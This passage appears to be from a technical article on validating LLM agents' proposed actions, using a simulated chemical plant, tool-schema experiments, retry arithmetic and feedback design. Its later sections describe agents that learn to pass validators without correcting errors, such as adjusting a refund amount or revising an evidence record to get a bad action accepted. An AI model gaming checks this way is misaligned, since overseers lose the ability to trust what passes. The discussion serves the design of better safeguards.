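| Qwen3 8B, after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

On the event-driven schedule, validation made almost no difference to the three stronger models. Together they stopped the plant 21 times in 60 runs without validation, and 20 or 21 times with each of the four validators. Most of the improvement over having no agent came from the models' proposals.

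One reason is that the validators had little left to improve. In seven scenarios, four with a loss of cooling and three with a leaking drum, nearly every configuration failed. For the four cooling failures, a separate search found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its safety limits.

Validation helped GPT-5 nano more when it could act every five minutes, perhaps because it had more chances to do harm. In one run without validation, it responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no agent. The digital twin instead selected a reduction in the flow through the plant, which kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

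The judge made things worse for GPT-5 nano on this schedule. It let through some proposals that led to shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped.

### Why the smallest model gained the most

The contrast is clearest with Llama 3.2 3B, where the plant stopped 13 times without validation, 15 times with the model judge, and 7 times with ADMIT's deterministic checks. The researchers estimate that the ADMIT version saved $235,000 compared with having no agent, while the judge version saved $70,000.

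Blocking Llama's bad commands can't explain much of the gain from validation, because blocking can't produce an action that the model never proposed. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when it had no validator, but with ADMIT it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes.

Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that ADMIT guided the small model toward a usable command by requiring a record with each proposal and suggesting remedies after a rejection. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the record from that of the checks, so a developer might get some of the same benefit by asking for the record without rejecting any proposals.

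### Rejections, time and money

ADMIT rejected proposals mostly for missing or misordered procedural steps and for evidence that wasn't in the trusted log. The digital twin rejected them mostly because it predicted they wouldn't restore normal operation within 30 minutes.

With GPT-5 nano on the five-minute schedule, the digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, yet this configuration tied for the fewest stops. This is probably because its fallback rule allowed the system to carry out a rejected proposal if it was better than doing nothing. If the system had blocked every proposal that failed the test, the plant might have received almost no help.

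The costs for GPT-5 nano on the event-driven schedule were:

| Configuration | Saving compared with no agent | Tokens for all 20 scenarios | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | $233,000 | 0.9 million | 8 seconds |
| Model judge | $245,000 | 2.7 million | 20 seconds |
| Digital twin | $232,000 | 2.8 million | 118 seconds |
| ADMIT without projection | $265,000 | 4.8 million | 28 seconds |
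| ADMIT with projection | $237,000 | 8.0 million | 99 seconds |

These 100 runs together cost $1.58 in fees to the model's provider. The savings depend heavily on an assumed charge of $20,000 per shutdown, which accounts for about 90% of the loss without an agent.

Delay is the more serious drawback, but it didn't affect the experiment's results because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and validator worked. In the fastest scenario, a failed pump stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after the fault began. With the digital twin, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds, or almost 6.8 minutes, per decision. In a real plant that failed as quickly, the decision could have arrived just as the plant shut down.

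The study also ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. Another limit is that the digital twin was an exact copy of the plant. The configurations had different fallback rules, and the ADMIT versions may have used a different planning step, so the table compares complete systems and not just their checks.

Adding a simulation to ADMIT increased the number of stops for GPT-5 nano and Llama and reduced it by one for Qwen3. These results are hard to interpret. The simulation may have blocked actions that would have delayed a shutdown, but the differences are small enough that another set of runs might reverse them.

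### Right actions in the wrong form

Mistaken refusals are much easier to measure when the application rejects the right action because the model wrote it in a form that the schema doesn't allow.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* by rewriting tool schemas without changing what the tools could do. For example, a home-heating system has a `set_thermostat` tool and a dozen others. The rewritten version has one tool, `execute`, and the model has to name the operation in an argument. Code can translate any call to the new tool back into the original action.

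Many models kept calling `set_thermostat` after the tool had disappeared. By default, the application rejected these calls with an error, and the model could try again. The researchers then repeated the test, but had the application execute each such call as the action it decoded to. They counted a task as successful only if the agent performed all the right actions and no others.

With the single merged tool, accepting these calls raised success by 69 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 38 for Qwen3-4B and 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the application rejected the calls, Qwen3-30B-A3B completed only about 7% of tasks, compared with 77% using the original tools. The model could choose the right action, but the error messages weren't enough to make it write the call correctly.

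In other cases, rejecting the call and letting the model retry worked better. The advantage was 13 points for Qwen2.5-14B when each category of tools had its own merged tool. When the model had to look up the available operations first, the advantage was 11 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 6 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Executing a badly written call may carry out an action the model chose poorly, while a rejection lets it choose again before anything has changed.

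In the cases where accepting a malformed proposal helped, the translation was exact, so these results don't justify guessing what a proposal means. A shop that renames `refund` to `issue_refund`, for example, could safely treat the old name as an alias, then check the translated proposal like any other.

The application can also prevent many of these errors without accepting invalid calls. When Liu and colleagues used constrained decoding to force Qwen3-30B-A3B's first call to fit the merged schema, its success rate rose from 7% to 74%, almost as large a gain as they got by accepting its invalid calls. One sentence explaining the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 64%. But constrained decoding lowered the newer Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12 points, so developers should test it on their own model first.

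The problem may also be smaller in newer models. For the Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B, accepting off-schema calls never added more than two points. But even a newer model can score poorly if the application discards invalid calls without explanation. Qwen3.5-27B lost only one point from merging the tools when it could see errors and retry. On the Berkeley function-calling test, where the researchers dropped invalid calls silently, merging cut its score from 73% to 6%. The tasks were different, so the lack of error messages may explain only part of that loss.

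### What to do after a failed check

The simplest way to handle a failed check is to block the action. This works when waiting does little harm, as with most refunds and bank transfers. But in the acetone plant, blocking an action left the fault in place, and faults that got no response usually stopped the plant.

Asking the model for a correction makes sense when the model can get the missing information, for example by looking up an order number or converting cents to dollars. If only the customer has the information, such as which lamp she meant, the application should ask her.

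Employees can help when a decision requires judgment or authority, but reviews take time, and many of the proposals they review will have been rejected by mistake. An agent can also hand a problem to a person too soon. *Think Before You Act* describes a check for this in JevAct. Before the agent gives up on a customer's phone problem, a model looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried.

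With JevAct, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of simulated telecom tasks in all three attempts, up from 39.5%. That result is for the whole system, which also checks changes to data. A test with a different model playing the customer didn't show a similar gain. For airline tasks, the researchers turned off the hand-off check because it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

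The last option is a safer substitute. If the shop can't verify a refund, it can put the request on hold and tell the customer when to expect an answer. An agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or reserve a hotel room with free cancellation. The substitute needs its own checks, because even one that looks harmless, such as store credit, can harm a customer who needs the cash.

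### What repeated attempts do

Retries can let a wrong proposal past any fallible validator, not just an inconsistent judge. If every attempt is wrong, each has a 0.2 chance of passing, and the results are independent, then the chance that at least one of four passes is:

*1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59*

A validator that catches 80% of wrong proposals therefore stops only about 41% of these requests. A second attempt alone raises the chance of a false acceptance from 20% to 36%.

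In practice, some attempts are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that covers this. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, then with up to *N* attempts:

*chance of carrying out a right proposal = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)*

More attempts raise the second part of the formula toward 1, but they don't change *a / s*, the share of accepted proposals that are right. The formula's result can't exceed that share, so further attempts add little once almost every request gets a proposal accepted.

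Suppose a validator accepts 90% of correct proposals and 20% of wrong ones. The model gets easy requests right on 80% of attempts and hard ones on 10%.

| Request and number of attempts | Right action | Wrong action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Easy, up to four | 94% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Hard, one attempt | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Hard, up to four | 24% | 48% | 28% |

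Retries remove nearly all the mistaken refusals of easy requests and add few wrong actions, but on hard requests they produce two wrong actions for every right one. An application that must use the same retry limit for both should keep it low if wrong actions would do serious harm.

The application can't directly identify hard requests, but a rejection makes it more likely that a request is hard. If 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard, about 8% of the proposals accepted on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 12% on the second attempt, 22% on the third and 38% on the fourth, because most of the easy requests have already passed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics, where a solution that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false acceptance. The shop could therefore let early acceptances go through automatically and send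 fourth-attempt acceptances to a person.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that retry each step until a check accepts the proposed action. With the easy requests above, about 5.3% of accepted actions are wrong, so a task with 10 such steps has a 42% chance of including at least one wrong action. Requiring two independent checks to accept each action would reduce that chance to about 12%. The extra check would block more correct proposals, raising the average number of attempts per step from 1.3 to 1.5.

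All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. In one of Iyengar's examples, a model solved math problems on 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within 10 attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Judges' mistakes aren't independent either. On another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges.

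Correlation between attempts can make retries less dangerous as well as less useful. If the model repeats the same wrong order and the validator returns the same result each time, four attempts are no more likely to pass than one. But the probability can also exceed 0.59, because a model given the reason for a rejection can change exactly the part that failed.

Retries can also spoil a proposal that was right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) considers what happens if every flagged answer is replaced by a second attempt. If *π* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *R* the share of those that the retry fixes, and *D* the share of right ones that it breaks, then retrying helps only if:

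*π × R > (1 − π) × D*

In the earlier example, 30 of the 68 rejected refunds were wrong. If a retry fixes half of those and breaks 10% of the 38 right ones, the number of right proposals rises by about 11. If it breaks 40% of the right ones, the gain disappears. The study found only small gains. Its best method answered 15 more of 1,319 questions correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

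### Feedback that corrects the proposal

The strongest evidence that feedback can correct a proposal comes from *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), which tested two models on 50 small text-adventure games. For each game, a model had up to four attempts to write a short plan, such as going east, opening a chest and taking an object. Code rejected any plan that contained an impossible command.

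The researchers varied what the code told the model:

| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A general error message | 14 | 8 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Telling the model where it went wrong helped very little. Most of the improvement came from listing what it could do instead, and the format of the list hardly mattered. In a subset of 15 games, doubling the limit from four attempts to eight gave no extra wins with the general error message, because the model got no new information to use in the extra attempts.

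JevAct compared real feedback with a placebo that flagged every change to data once, whether or not it was wrong. On airline tasks with GPT-4.1, success was 50% with no check, 50% with the placebo and 72% with the full system. The placebo gave the model a second chance without raising its success rate, so the content of the feedback mattered.

For gpt-oss-120b, however, either asking for an unconditional recheck or flagging calls at random raised the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did. A company that tested only its real validator might credit it with an improvement that came from having the model recheck its work.

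### Feedback that teaches the model to pass

Feedback can also help a wrong proposal pass validation. Suppose a customer wants a $95 refund for a kettle, and the model proposes refunding $95 on order 48213, which is for the $42.50 lamp. The validator rejects the proposal and reports that only $42.50 is left to refund on that order. The model lowers the amount to $42.50, and the proposal passes, now with the wrong amount as well as the wrong order.

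Ray and Goyal's results suggest that something similar happened in the games. With Qwen, listing the valid commands in prose cut the number of games that ended on an invalid command from 35 to 2, but wins rose by only 21. That leaves about 12 games in which the model stopped making invalid commands but still lost, probably because its plans were valid but didn't reach the goal. With Llama, there were about 16 such games.

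These failures were visible because the games had a separate test for success. A shop issuing a refund has no such test. If its validator lists orders 48213 and 48231 as valid alternatives, the model can choose either one and pass validation.

OperAItor's ADMIT checks allow another version of this problem. The model can correct the record attached to a proposal, such as its list of evidence, and resubmit the same commands. This is useful if the action was right and only the record was incomplete, but it also lets a model get a bad action accepted by learning what the record must contain. The study doesn't report how often either happened.

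Training can strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Qwen3-4B on several rewritten schemas. The trained model passed 97% to 99% of short tests of whether it could call tools in the required form. But its average score on four sets of more realistic tasks rose by only 3 points with the schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points with the others.

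Rejecting invalid calls during training still helped the model learn in other runs. After training on one unfamiliar way of calling tools, it completed 49% of tasks with a different one if invalid calls had been rejected, compared with 9% if they had been executed. Explaining the rejections made no difference. Each result came from a single training run, and other settings gave much lower scores, so the exact figures may not hold up.

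Better feedback can reduce the risk that a model learns to pass the check without correcting its mistake. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system whose feedback identifies the rule the model broke and the records the new values should come from. The model writes a database query to get those values, and code checks both the result and its source. In the kettle example, the validator's feedback could direct the model to find the order that contains the item the customer named, so that it focuses on the fact it got wrong instead of the number that would pass.

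A validator's feedback can't correct errors that the validator doesn't detect. JevAct's developers examined 101 wrong calls and found that 42 passed every question the validator asks, because the questions covered the company's policy and not the customer's request. To find such errors, a company has to compare a sample of accepted actions with what customers wanted, including actions that passed only after a retry. If it trains the agent on the validator's verdicts, it also needs separate tests that the agent never receives feedback on.
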